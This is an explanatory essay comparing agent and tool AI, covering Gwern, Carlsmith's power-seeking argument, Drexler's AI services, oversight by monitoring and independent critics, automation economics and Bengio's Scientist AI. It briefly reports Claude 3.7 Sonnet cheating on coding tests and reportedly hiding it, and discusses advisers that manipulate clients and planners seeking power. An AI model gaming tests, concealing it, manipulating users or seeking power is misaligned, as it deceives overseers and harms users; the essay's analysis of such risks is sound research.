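A toy problem shows how much such choices can reduce the number of examples a program needs. Points on a line from 0 to 1 are red below a hidden threshold and blue above it. A program that is given the colours of randomly chosen points needs roughly 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If the program can choose the points, it can always test the middle of the range where the threshold might be, which halves the range each time. Ten points are then enough, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. In general, for an error of ε, the number of examples falls from the order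 of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). The reduction is usually smaller in practice. Gwern cites possible gains of 50 per cent or more for experiments that concentrate on the quantities that are hardest to estimate.

His best-known case is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games. Programs that learn only from human games can also fail badly in positions no competent player would reach.

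Much of this evidence depends on defining "action" very broadly. Gwern counts attention as action, although attention is the mechanism that lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than others. The transformer relies on attention, but a transformer that translates a letter for someone to read is still tool AI. So is a program that picks its own examples from a fixed library. Karnofsky explicitly allowed tools some safe ways to collect data.

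The argument applies to agents in the narrower sense only where learning requires acting in the outside world, such as running laboratory experiments or dealing with customers. A tool would then need permission for each action, and waiting for it would limit how fast the tool could learn, just as review limits the trading firm.

### Can an agent always imitate a tool?

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except report its findings, so it can do anything a tool can. If *T* is the set of possible tools, *A* is the larger set of agents that contains it, and *V* measures performance, then

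$$\max_{x \in A} V(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in T} V(x).$$

This is correct, but developers get whatever system their training produces, which may not be the best member of either set. Gwern limits his claim to agents that have enough data to learn when to stop acting and that look far enough ahead to benefit from their exploration. He also concedes that agents are harder to build, may need more data, and can take much more computation to train.

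Suppose $10 million buys either a tool that gets 90 per cent of its answers right or an agent that gets 85 per cent right because part of its training went into learning when to act. For $100 million, the tool reaches 92 per cent and the agent 97. These invented figures are consistent with the proof, but a firm with $10 million should still buy the tool. Gwern expects the advantage of agents to grow as computers get bigger and tasks get harder. He may well be right, but that is a prediction about training that the proof doesn't support.

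The larger set also contains worse systems. For example, an agent can delete the wrong database, while a tool can only recommend deleting it. A buyer who can't tell good agents from bad ones may sensibly prefer a tool, even if the best agent would perform better.

### Carlsmith's three incentives

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers a more specific kind of system, one that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, using a model of the world good enough to show what it could achieve by gaining power over people. AlphaGo plans but lacks this strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. A system that only answers questions, and that customers use as tool AI, could still qualify, because the definition depends on how the system arrives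 at its output and not on whether a person approves it.

He gives three reasons to expect such systems and puts the most weight on their usefulness. To sell a new product or run an experiment, someone has to predict what different actions would lead to and choose one, often in unfamiliar circumstances with little room for trial and error. AI that couldn't do this would be much less useful to businesses and armies.

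Planners may also be the cheapest way to automate tasks that don't require planning. Many useful jobs come with little training data, so a developer might train a single system that plans and learns quickly, then adapt it to each job, rather than automate the jobs one by one. Carlsmith compares this to a market for wooden tables. If the cheapest wood is flammable, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would pay just as much for tables that don't burn.

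Planning could also arise as a by-product of training. A system trained to predict text might come to plan internally because planning improves its predictions, and the developer might not be able to tell that it is planning.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument. It argues that laboratories are trying to build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them, and that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven anyway. One of its examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. Users reported that it sometimes hid the cheating. Neither the users nor Anthropic wanted this, so the case shows that training can produce unintended behaviour, but cheating on a test is very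 different from planning to gain power.

Carlsmith is more cautious than many people who share his conclusion. He notes that tasks such as translation don't seem to need planning, that specialised systems may need less of it, and that the dangers of planners could push developers towards other designs. He also thinks that claims of the form "humans use Y to do X, so AI will need Y to do X" have a "quite poor" track record. In 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though both tasks might have been expected to need high-level planning. Self-driving cars managed with little understanding of their surroundings beyond the road.

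This caution mainly weakens the argument from usefulness, which starts from how people do these jobs. It doesn't affect Gwern's argument about delay, which depends on how long the human reviewer takes, not on how the machine works.

Carlsmith also considers how a company might automate its chief executive's long-term planning without building a single planner. One system would propose plans, another would forecast the earnings from each, a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth would divide the plan into tasks. The combination pursues profit, though no single system does. (*Reframing Superintelligence*, by Drexler, 2019, bases a rival view of advanced AI on services like these.) People could do some of the work as a check on the rest, though Carlsmith expects pressure to replace them as the automated parts get faster. He would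 find it "a substantial source of comfort" if planners turned out to have no special advantage at the tasks people want done.

### Assistants and substitutes

The three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs, make a related argument in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). In their example, a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a human cleaner, but every room still needs a person. A humanoid robot that does the whole job removes this limit, so a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once. The founders think the same logic applies to virtually every job, and that full automation is therefore inevitable.

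However many robots a company can add, each is worth buying only if it does the work for less than a person would. A cleaner who earns $20 an hour and cleans two rooms in that time costs $10 a room. If better equipment lets the cleaner finish four rooms an hour, the robot has to cost less than $5 a room. Improvements in assistants can therefore delay the replacement of workers, at least while there are enough of them to hire. The argument that autonomous systems have an advantage because more can be added is more convincing for office work, where another copy of a program costs only the computing it uses, than for robots that someone has to build and repair.

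Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will augment workers in the short run because its abilities are limited. But they give no date for the long run, so even decades of successful assistants wouldn't prove them wrong. Much of their confidence comes from claims about the history of technology, which need separate evidence. They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

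### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak accepts that agents will be useful but doubts that their intelligence comes from agency. He compares a language model to a forklift in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), published on the blog Windows on Theory. A forklift lets a weak person lift more than a champion weightlifter but has no plans of its own. Developers spend the vast majority of a model's computation on training it to continue existing text, which produces a general problem-solver that a person or an AI agent can use. In a later discussion, Barak imagined a stock-trading agent that runs on GPT-4 and estimated that the underlying predictor would account for 99.9 per cent of the computation.

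Stored text gives a model something to learn from at every token, across trillions of tokens, whereas an agent may work for an hour to receive a single score. This difference challenges Gwern's claim that agents learn better. Gwern's toy problem assumes that each example is hard to obtain, so choosing examples carefully helps. With trillions of easily obtained examples, a system can learn a great deal without choosing any of them.

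Computation is an imperfect measure of what each stage contributes, though, since a short final stage can add an ability that the earlier training didn't provide. As post-training has become more important, Barak's description now fits language models less well than in 2023.

His argument also does little to weaken the economic case for agents, and may strengthen it. If nearly all the cost of building an agent lies in a predictor that already exists, many firms can afford to turn that predictor into an agent. Barak expects that this would make a world of many competing agents more likely than one dominated by a single AI, though he adds that such a world might not be safer.

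### How much goal-directedness buyers want

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who researches arguments about AI risk, questions the step from "agents are useful" to "dangerous agents will be common". Grace points out that people use "goal-directed" for very different things. These range from a thermostat to a perfect utility maximiser, which always takes whichever action best serves its goal and so has a reason to seize any resource that might help. A cleverer thermostat might also open the windows, and one much further along the scale might build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

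Buyers want to give a system an objective and have it work out the details. Grace argues that a system can do much of this without resembling a maximiser. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to keep the house tidy, and it would have no tendency to become more single-minded.

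Buyers also have reasons to avoid systems close to the maximising end. If giving a maximiser the right goal is as hard as many safety researchers believe, its owner will be among the first to suffer from the mistakes. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects the market to favour systems that achieve much of what their users want without too many side effects. She thinks these systems will probably still have more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

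Grace's argument is compatible with Gwern's economic point, since a rule-following robot that works without approval is an agent in the sense that matters for speed and cost. Her argument undermines the assumption that such an agent would also try to take control of everything around it. It is weakest against the by-products Carlsmith describes, because buyers can't reject a system for single-mindedness that doesn't show up in testing. Grace says she doesn't know what kind of system current training methods most naturally produce, though in 2022 she guessed it was closer to the rule-following robot.

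## The view that AI develops as services and combined systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, starts from how developers produce AI and what people use it for, whereas arguments about agents usually compare one autonomous system with one tool. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argues that AI could become superhuman at every task without any single system that has all the abilities, pursues goals in the world and improves itself. He calls that kind of single system an "AGI agent" and his own model "comprehensive AI services".

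### Research, development and services

Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, presents the model as a chain of questions. Research and development produces AI systems, which perform tasks and so provide services to people or other programs. Research and development also consists of tasks, which AI can take over one by one. As it does, AI improves faster, and eventually developers can produce a new service whenever someone wants one. Drexler regards this ability as general intelligence, even if no single system has it.

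A service is limited in its task, time and resources, but not in its intelligence. Sotala (2020) notes in a reference entry on the model that a superhuman translator would count as a service, even though it would need to know a great deal of history, science and engineering. A reinforcement learning agent that works in separate episodes, each with a definite end, would also count. Drexler therefore does not object to agents as products, but he denies that developers need a self-modifying agent to make rapid progress.

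Part of his argument is that AI separates learning from competence. The two normally go together in people, although an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. A developer, however, can train an AI system, freeze it and sell copies that never learn anything more.

Central training also gives the developer far more experience to learn from. If 100,000 self-driving cars each cover 30 miles a day, their developer can learn from 3 million miles of driving daily. One car would need about 274 years to collect as much. A car that rewrote its own software from its own experience couldn't compete, and Drexler thinks the same is true of most self-improving systems.

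Drexler could point to early examples of automated AI research. By 2017, researchers had programs that searched for better network designs and training methods. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected this to continue for some time. But even partial automation lets researchers test their ideas faster, and some of those ideas improve the automation.

### Matching tasks to services

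A collection of narrow programs is of little use to a customer who has to find the right one. Drexler suggests representing each task and each service as a list of numbers, or vector, so that similar tasks lie close together. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between a request *q* and a service *k*:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}.$$

Suppose a request has the vector (0.8, 0.6). A service at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and one at (1, 0) scores 0.8, so the system sends the request to the first. Real vectors would have hundreds of numbers or more, and training would adjust them until requests matched suitable services. If no service came close, the system could pass the request to a service that builds new ones. To the customer, all of this would look like one program that could do almost anything.

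### What a single agent would add

Drexler's main argument against the AGI agent is that it would add little to what AI services could already provide. Companies and armies want AI to drive cars, design spacecraft and disarm opponents, and none of these jobs requires every ability. A system that could improve itself would, by definition, be able to build AI systems. Its developers could use that ability to make whatever products their customers wanted, and would gain nothing by confining it to an agent.

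He adds that a single agent only looks simpler. Designing an aircraft requires interpreting the customer's request, turning it into a specification, generating candidate designs, simulating them and comparing the results. An AGI agent would have to take the same steps, but its developers would find them harder to inspect.

Separate components can also check one another. One system can propose a plan while others compete to find its faults. Drexler rejects the common assumption that a group of rational agents amounts to one big agent, because their preferences can't be merged in any standard way and a client can choose which of the rival agents to consult, which isn't possible with a single agent.

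Drexler's argument from efficiency has aged less well. He compares AI components to vehicles. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and he argues that optimising a program for one task should likewise strip out its other abilities. He writes that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument works if every extra ability takes extra resources. But when a developer adapts a general language model to answer insurance queries, the model keeps most of its other abilities, whether or not the insurer wants them.

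Some buyers also want results that no bounded service provides. Someone who wants to get richer may prefer an agent that looks for any way to make money and keeps going. Drexler acknowledges that such agents present "particularly difficult problems". He thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone stops them, because so many want to and advanced services would make it easier. But he predicts that powerful services will come first, or readily could, and will leave little practical need for AGI agents.

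The words "or readily could" make the forecast hard to test. Drexler describes his model as mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. If a laboratory builds a general agent first, a critic can treat this as evidence against the description, while a supporter can say the laboratory ignored good advice.

### Oversight at speed

Gwern's argument that human review slows a machine down applies only when the machine has to wait for the reviewer. Drexler distinguishes three ways people can be involved in automated research. They can participate in it, which may cause delays. They can guide it by setting goals and judging results. Or they can monitor it by watching what the systems exchange, what resources they use and what their products can do, and step in if something looks wrong. Guidance and monitoring can run alongside the research, so they needn't slow it.

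He limits this claim to basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, whose results don't have to affect the outside world directly. Applications need more human involvement, but he sees this as part of the job, just as architects must take time to find out what their clients want.

The division was easier to draw in 2019. A laboratory may now use the same language model to write its research code and to serve its customers, so an improvement made in research can soon reach the public. Monitoring alongside the work can also fall behind. If automated researchers make 500 changes a day and the staff can understand 20 of them, the staff may not know when to shut the project down, even though they still can.

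For decisions in the outside world, Drexler separates tactics from strategy. Missile defence and high-frequency trading reward speed, so he expects machines to control them. Strategic decisions can usually be made slowly. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, for example, although that strategy calls for an immediate counterstrike. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose from a short list. Drexler expects senior people to keep the power to make strategic decisions because they will want to. That seems right about heads of government, but much of the pressure to automate falls on the many decisions between a missile launch and a national strategy.

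Human choice is also worth little if the adviser manipulates it. Drexler's remedy depends on how developers score advice. Let *V*(*a*) be the value of following advice *a*, and *p*(*a*) the chance that the client follows it. If ignored advice is worth nothing, an adviser scored on results maximises

$$p(a)\,V(a).$$

Suppose the better plan is worth 100 but the client has only a 0.3 chance of accepting it, while a worse plan is worth 60 and has a 0.9 chance. The expected values are 30 and 54, so the adviser recommends the worse plan. It could also raise its score by exaggerating the benefits of either plan. If developers score only *V*(*a*), the value given that the client accepts, the better plan scores 100 and the worse one 60, and persuading the client does not raise the adviser's score.

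Drexler's solution works only if someone wants to use it. He warns that if AI companies compete for users, the most popular adviser may be the most flattering or alarming one. Competition would then reward the persuasion that his scoring rule removes.

### What language models changed

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report and judged that its abstract account of AI development still fitted well, although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated.

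Language models supported his view that learning can be separated from action, since they had learned much about the world from text without acting in it. Developers were using models to generate training data for other models and to give feedback on their answers, which matched his account of AI research improving AI without a self-modifying agent. He had also predicted that AI could learn what people approve of from books, news and other records. He thought language models now did this, and that other systems could consult them before acting.

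He had expected specialised systems to provide different services, and hadn't foreseen that one general technology would translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. But he noted that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions. A general model can make specialisation cheaper because developers don't have to build each system from scratch.

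In his argument about complexity, he had doubted that anyone would gain by combining many abilities in one system. Language models showed that it could be done and could save work, and he conceded that this weakened the argument significantly, though not decisively. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. A language model may have no lasting goals of its own, but it can play a character who does, and if somebody connects it to tools, the character's actions can have real effects.

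Drexler still saw no good argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised group of systems. He expected the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions and coordinate other models, eventually doing everything a helpful general agent would do. Customers would then notice little difference between these services and a single agent. The two views would still differ on how the system is built and whether people can inspect, replace and stop its parts.

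### General intelligence from many limited agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues develop this idea for a world where agents are already common. They argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills and different access to tools and data. The group would be generally intelligent even though no single agent in it was.

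On this view, AI agents could combine in two ways. They could form a group that acts as a unit, as people do in a corporation, and the result might be a fully automated firm. Or they could trade in a market without a shared plan. Each agent would act on its own incentives and information, and prices would combine what the agents know. For example, an agent that needs a protein analysed could pay another agent to do it without understanding proteins itself. If the price of that work rose, other agents could infer that the skill is scarce.

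The range of tasks a combined system can do depends on how much its agents differ in what they can do. Three agents that can each do 40 of the 100 kinds of task in an office might cover all 100 between them. If they are copies of one model with the same tools, they still cover only 40, although they finish the work faster. Many of today's agents run on a few general models, so differences in their tools, data and permissions may matter more than differences in the models.

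In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues conclude that testing and aligning agents one at a time isn't enough, because a dangerous ability could appear only when several harmless-looking agents work together. They propose running agents in "sandbox" economies that are wholly or partly closed off from the human economy, with audits, reputations and market rules to limit collective harm. Their aim is to control the group itself, whereas Drexler treats the division into parts mainly as an opportunity for control, although he also warned that groups of services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

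### Tasks that don't divide, and firms that don't stop growing

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler, objected in 2019 that many complex tasks don't split into separate subtasks. He gave the example of writing his comments, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Ngo accepted that advanced AI might have parts, but he expected systems that learned their own internal organisation to outcompete systems whose parts people had specified or could even understand.

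Drexler's report describes a translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, the small networks came to specialise in odd features of grammar and meaning. This supports Drexler's claim that hard tasks favour a division of labour. The example also supports the other side, because control through separate components depends on people knowing what each component is for, and nobody had assigned these roles or would have thought of them.

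Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a different problem in the same year. Companies gain from size, but they also become harder to coordinate as they grow, partly because their employees want different things. This helps explain why they stop growing. If copies of one AI did all the work and served the same person, most of those conflicts would disappear, and a single company could take over much more of the economy.

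Dai's argument doesn't require a unitary agent, because a company could get the same benefit from thousands of services that it owned and trained itself. Drexler also allows for this, saying that automated research is compatible with either strong centralisation or none. Common ownership is a greater threat to Drexler's system of checks. Rival providers have a reason to expose mistakes in each other's services, while a critic and a proposer from the same company may have the same owner and the same blind spots.

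### Telling a set of services from an agent

Carlsmith's automated chief executive is a set of four services that together behave like an agent. Suppose the one that checks whether plans are legal and ethical wrongly passes 1 per cent of harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent. If the proposing system generates *n* harmful plans among its other ideas, the chance that at least one gets through is

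$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

For 100 harmful plans this is about 63 per cent, and for 500 it is over 99 per cent. If harmful plans tend to make more money, the company will often choose one, even though no component was built to deceive anyone.

If a check misses 1 per cent of harmful plans, the chance that at least one of 500 such plans gets through is above 99 per cent. Drexler would add an independent critic. If the critic also misses 1 per cent, only one harmful plan in 10,000 gets past both, and the chance that at least one of the 500 gets through falls to about 5 per cent. If the critic uses the same underlying model and makes exactly the same mistakes, that chance stays above 99 per cent. The number of components is therefore a poor guide to safety unless someone has also measured how often they fail together.

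Drexler sees no sharp line between services and agents, but an investigator could look for differences in behaviour. One test is to stop sending requests. A set of services finishes its tasks and stops, while an agent with a continuing goal finds more to do. Another test is to block the system's plan. Even a route planner looks for another road when one is closed, so a second attempt is weak evidence of an agent. Seeking more money, time or access than the system was given is stronger evidence.

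None of Carlsmith's four systems would fail alone, so the investigator would have to test the whole combination. The result could also change without new technology if managers stopped choosing each plan and releasing the money themselves.

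## The view that the direction of development can be chosen

Some economists think markets can produce a worse kind of AI than developers could have built with the same money and talent. They accept that developers follow profit, but what is profitable depends on taxes, wages and research habits, all of which governments and researchers can change.

Most of this work is about automation and augmentation rather than agents and tool AI. The two distinctions overlap but aren't the same. A system that replaced a nurse altogether would have to be an agent, but an agent that does a nurse's paperwork overnight without needing approval can still augment the nurse by leaving more time for patients.

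### Directed technical change

"Directed Technical Change" (2002), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, treats inventors as businesspeople who choose which group of workers to invent for. Early models of economic growth had assumed that technical progress was neutral between groups. In Acemoglu's model, an invention that helps a scarce group produce more is valuable because the goods that group makes are expensive, but an abundant group offers a bigger market.

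Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. If there are *H* skilled workers and *L* unskilled ones, then for a given state of technology, the profit from inventing for the skilled, relative to the unskilled, is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{H}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}.$$

If σ is 2, doubling the number of skilled workers raises this relative profit by about 41 per cent. If σ is 0.5, the same doubling halves it. A government that sends more people to university may therefore change what inventors work on.

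That model covers tools that make workers more productive. In later work with Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu added automation, in which machines take over tasks. Firms start with the tasks where machines have the biggest advantage and stop where a worker and a machine cost the same, so they gain very little from the last tasks they automate. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and a machine does the same work for $29. The firm saves $1, but if the worker's time is worth only $20 in its next best use, society has spent $29 to free $20 worth of time. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation with such small gains "so-so".

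"The Wrong Kind of AI?" (2019) applied this reasoning to AI. It argued that the same technology could automate existing tasks or create new ones for people, as when software shows a teacher which pupils need a different kind of lesson. It also argued that companies were investing too much in automation and too little in creating new tasks. One reason it gave was that a few large technology companies pay for much of the research, and their business models rely on software that does a great deal with few employees.

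### Why developers may automate too much

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson begins with Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. He says imitating people has appealed to researchers ever since, partly because it makes for convenient projects. It is hard to find a problem that is new, useful and solvable. But a professor who assigns a graduate student the project of automating a task people already do knows that the task is possible and that someone wants it done.

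Managers have similar reasons. Labour is the largest cost in almost every company, and automating one worker's task is easy to test and doesn't require reorganising the business. Investors also like companies that can grow without hiring. Brynjolfsson thinks this leads firms to miss larger gains. Amazon, for example, changed how people find and buy books, whereas putting robot cashiers in existing bookshops would have cut costs only a little.

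Firms also don't bear all the harm when people lose their jobs. Brynjolfsson points to the effects on families and communities, including alcoholism and crime. Firms don't get all the benefit of training either, because staff who learn to work with AI may leave for a competitor. Workers have bargaining power when a company can't do without their knowledge, but they lose it once the company can get that knowledge from a machine. If the machine's owners then gain political power too, the workers may have no way to recover, which is the trap in Brynjolfsson's title.

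He argues that augmentation is worth more than automation in the long run by imagining that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had unlimited pots and carts, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods, and new goods have brought new jobs. About 60 per cent of people work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

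This is a good argument against machines that only copy what people do now, but it is much weaker against general agents, which could also invent the new goods and do the new jobs. Brynjolfsson's evidence that whole jobs are hard to automate also predates the commercial use of language models. In 2018, he and two colleagues published a study of 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task.

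### The tax example

Tax can make a firm choose the more expensive method. Suppose a worker with an AI tool can do a job for 100 and a machine that replaces the worker costs 110. If the government adds 25 per cent to the cost of labour and 5 per cent to the cost of equipment, the firm compares

$$100 \times 1.25 = 125 \quad \text{with} \quad 110 \times 1.05 = 115.5.$$

The firm buys the machine, although the machine uses more resources than the worker. At these tax rates, a machine is cheaper for the firm whenever its pre-tax cost is less than 1.25/1.05, or about 1.19, times the worker's.

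The invented rates are close to those measured for the United States in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives a more recent estimate for equipment and software, using a different method and covering the tax law passed that year.

| | Tax on labour | Tax on equipment and software |
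|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 25% | 5% |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, 2010s | 25.5–33.5% | 10% |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, after the 2017 tax reform | 25.5–33.5% | 5% |
| Congressional Research Service, corporations after the 2025 law | Not estimated | 3.3% on equipment, 1.8% on software |
| Rates Acemoglu and colleagues consider best | 18.22% | 26.65% |

Taxes on equipment are low mainly because of "expensing", which lets a firm deduct the whole price of a machine from its taxable profit in the year of purchase. If a firm that pays 21 per cent tax buys a machine for $100, the deduction saves it $21, so its net spending is $79. If the machine then earns $10 a year, the firm keeps $7.90 after tax, which is 10 per cent of $79 and the same return it would have earned without any tax. Owners still pay some tax on dividends and capital gains, but firms that borrow also deduct the interest,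 which lowers the tax rate on equipment further. According to Quartz, servers, networking equipment and cooling equipment qualify for full expensing.

The measured rates apply to what a machine earns after wear and tear, whereas the surcharges in the example apply to its price. Suppose a $100 machine loses $15 of its value each year and its owner needs a return of $5 after tax. The machine has to bring in $20.26 a year if the effective tax rate is 5 per cent and $21.67 if the rate is 25 per cent, so raising the rate fivefold makes it only about 7 per cent more expensive to use. The Congressional Research Service finds similarly small effects. It estimates that the expensing rules in the 2025 law reduced the cost of using business assets by 2.3 per cent, enough to raise investment by about 1.4 per cent.

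Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to their preferred rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raise employment by 4.02 per cent, but raise overall welfare by only 0.38 per cent of consumption. If the government couldn't change existing taxes, they would add a 10.15 per cent tax on automation, so that firms would automate a task only if doing so cut costs by more than 10.15 per cent.

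Adam Michel rejects the whole comparison in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. He points out that firms deduct wages immediately too, so expensing gives machines the same treatment as labour. He also argues that payroll taxes mostly reduce workers' take-home pay. If the worker in the example bears the whole labour tax, the firm still pays 100 in total and has no reason to buy the machine. This objection is serious for the example but less so for Acemoglu and colleagues, whose model includes people who work less when their take-home pay falls.

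Michel also cites estimates that the average tax rate on investment is between about 25 and 35 per cent, roughly the same as on labour. But a firm deciding whether to buy one more machine considers the tax on that machine, and the Congressional Research Service warns that average rates can be misleading for such decisions.

The economists Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick raise other problems in comments published with the 2020 paper. Taxes should generally be lower on things whose supply falls more when they are taxed. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the supplies of capital and labour respond about equally, with elasticities of 0.65 and 0.7. Zwick cites estimates for capital of between 6 and 14, which would justify a much lower tax on capital. Katz doubts that tax officials could tell which software replaces workers and which helps them.

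That last objection matters most for the direction of AI. An assistant that helps a lawyer draft contracts and an agent that replaces the lawyer run on the same servers and get the same tax treatment. Zwick notes studies in which firms that bought more equipment because of expensing also spent more on wages, and employment stayed the same or rose. In another study, such firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Low taxes on machines clearly encourage investment in machines, but the evidence that they favour replacement over assistance is much weaker.

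### When steering is worth the trouble

Even if a government could steer innovation, it might do better to let companies build whatever is most productive and then redistribute the proceeds. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz compare the two approaches. They judge how good an innovation is for workers by whether it complements their labour, how much the affected workers earn, and what share of the product's value goes to labour. In 2020 they gave intelligent assistants that make workers more productive as an example of a labour-friendly innovation.

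Korinek and Stiglitz find in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026) that steering is more valuable where the social safety net works badly. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first, but beyond a certain point they fall and redistribution becomes the better policy.

An innovation that raises wages by a given percentage benefits workers less as wages become a smaller share of national income. If wages make up 60 per cent of national income, an innovation that raises them by a tenth gives workers another 6 per cent of national income. If wages have fallen to 5 per cent, the same innovation gives workers only half a per cent, and a 1 per cent tax on all other income would raise nearly twice as much. At that stage, Korinek and Stiglitz would steer innovation more towards human well-being than towards making workers productive.

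The case for steering AI towards augmentation may hold only for a limited time. It is strongest while most people still live on their wages, and it depends on people continuing to make the decisions that drive progress. In slides from 2022, Korinek and Stiglitz wrote that human decisions do so "for now, at least".

### Changing the order of inventions

Nick Bostrom proposed a more modest form of steering, which he called differential technological development, in a 2002 paper on existential risks. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons to be in place before many countries or groups could build such weapons. Changing the order in which technologies arrive can help even if people eventually invent everything they can.

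Luke Drago applies the idea to AI. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, wrote in October 2025 in reply to the founders of Mechanize, who think full automation is inevitable. His main precedent is renewable energy. It once cost much more than fossil fuels, but governments and investors supported it because of the harm that fossil fuels did, and it became cheap enough to compete. (He says it now provides close to half of all electricity, which is too high for the world as a whole. The figure was about a third in 2024.)

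Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, in a pattern called a learning curve. If costs fall by 20 per cent each time total production doubles, the cost after *n* doublings is

$$C_n = C_0 \times 0.8^{\,n}.$$

A technology that starts at twice its rival's price catches up after about 3.1 doublings of cumulative production, a nearly ninefold increase. Subsidies can keep it in production until then.

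Drago expects augmenting tools to have a learning curve of their own. People whose jobs are at risk will want tools that keep them competitive, and there are far more such people than companies that want to automate. Developers who sell to these more numerous and varied customers get feedback sooner than those who sell to slow-moving corporations. His company, Workshop Labs, is building models that are each trained on one person's knowledge and work only for that person. He also favours powerful narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

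The comparison with solar power assumes that the competing technology doesn't get cheaper at the same rate. Coal plants gained little from better solar panels, but AI tools and agents often run on the same models. When developers make a model cheaper or more reliable for a tool that assists lawyers, they usually also make it better for an agent that does a lawyer's job.

These shared improvements can also help augmentation. In *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, Donald (2025) models clean and dirty energy technologies where advances in either can improve the other, and finds that these spillovers can let clean technologies catch up without massive government intervention. Similarly, a firm that makes augmenting tools can use a model that another company paid billions to train, though it could lose any lead it gains just as easily.

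The market Drago describes for augmenting AI could also disappear, because people who have already lost their jobs can't pay much for tools. He accepts that the incentive to build such AI is strongest while ordinary people still have money to spend, so he wants developers to start now. He adds that very few people can advance the frontier of AI, so their choices about where to work have an unusually large effect, though he has a commercial interest in persuading them.

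### Scientist AI, an alternative design

The most detailed proposal for a different kind of advanced AI is the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, described with Cohen and other colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). This system would try to understand the world without trying to change it.

It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. For a question *x* and data *D*, the probability of an answer *y* is

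$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, T).$$

The Scientist AI weights each theory *T* in proportion to how well it explains the data and how simple it is. AIXI weights its hypotheses similarly, but it then chooses an action, which the Scientist AI does not do.

Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their mistakes and lies. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to treat a statement as an event that needs explaining. If a company writes that its drug is safe, one explanation is that the drug is safe, and another is that the company wants to sell it. The system has to assign probabilities to both.

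No computer could list every theory, so a neural network would learn to produce theories with the right frequencies. The proposal draws on the generative flow network, a method Bengio helped to develop. If one theory deserves three times as much weight as another, a system trained to maximise its score would always produce the first. A generative flow network learns to produce the first three times as often as the second, so its output still includes the less likely theory.

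This could make it useful as a guardrail for other AI systems. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings at a chemical plant. A theory with a weight of 0.9 gives the change a 0.1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and a theory with a weight of 0.1 gives it a 50 per cent chance. The combined risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.0509,$$

or about 5 per cent. If the plant's limit is 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the change. A system that relied only on the best theory would have allowed it.

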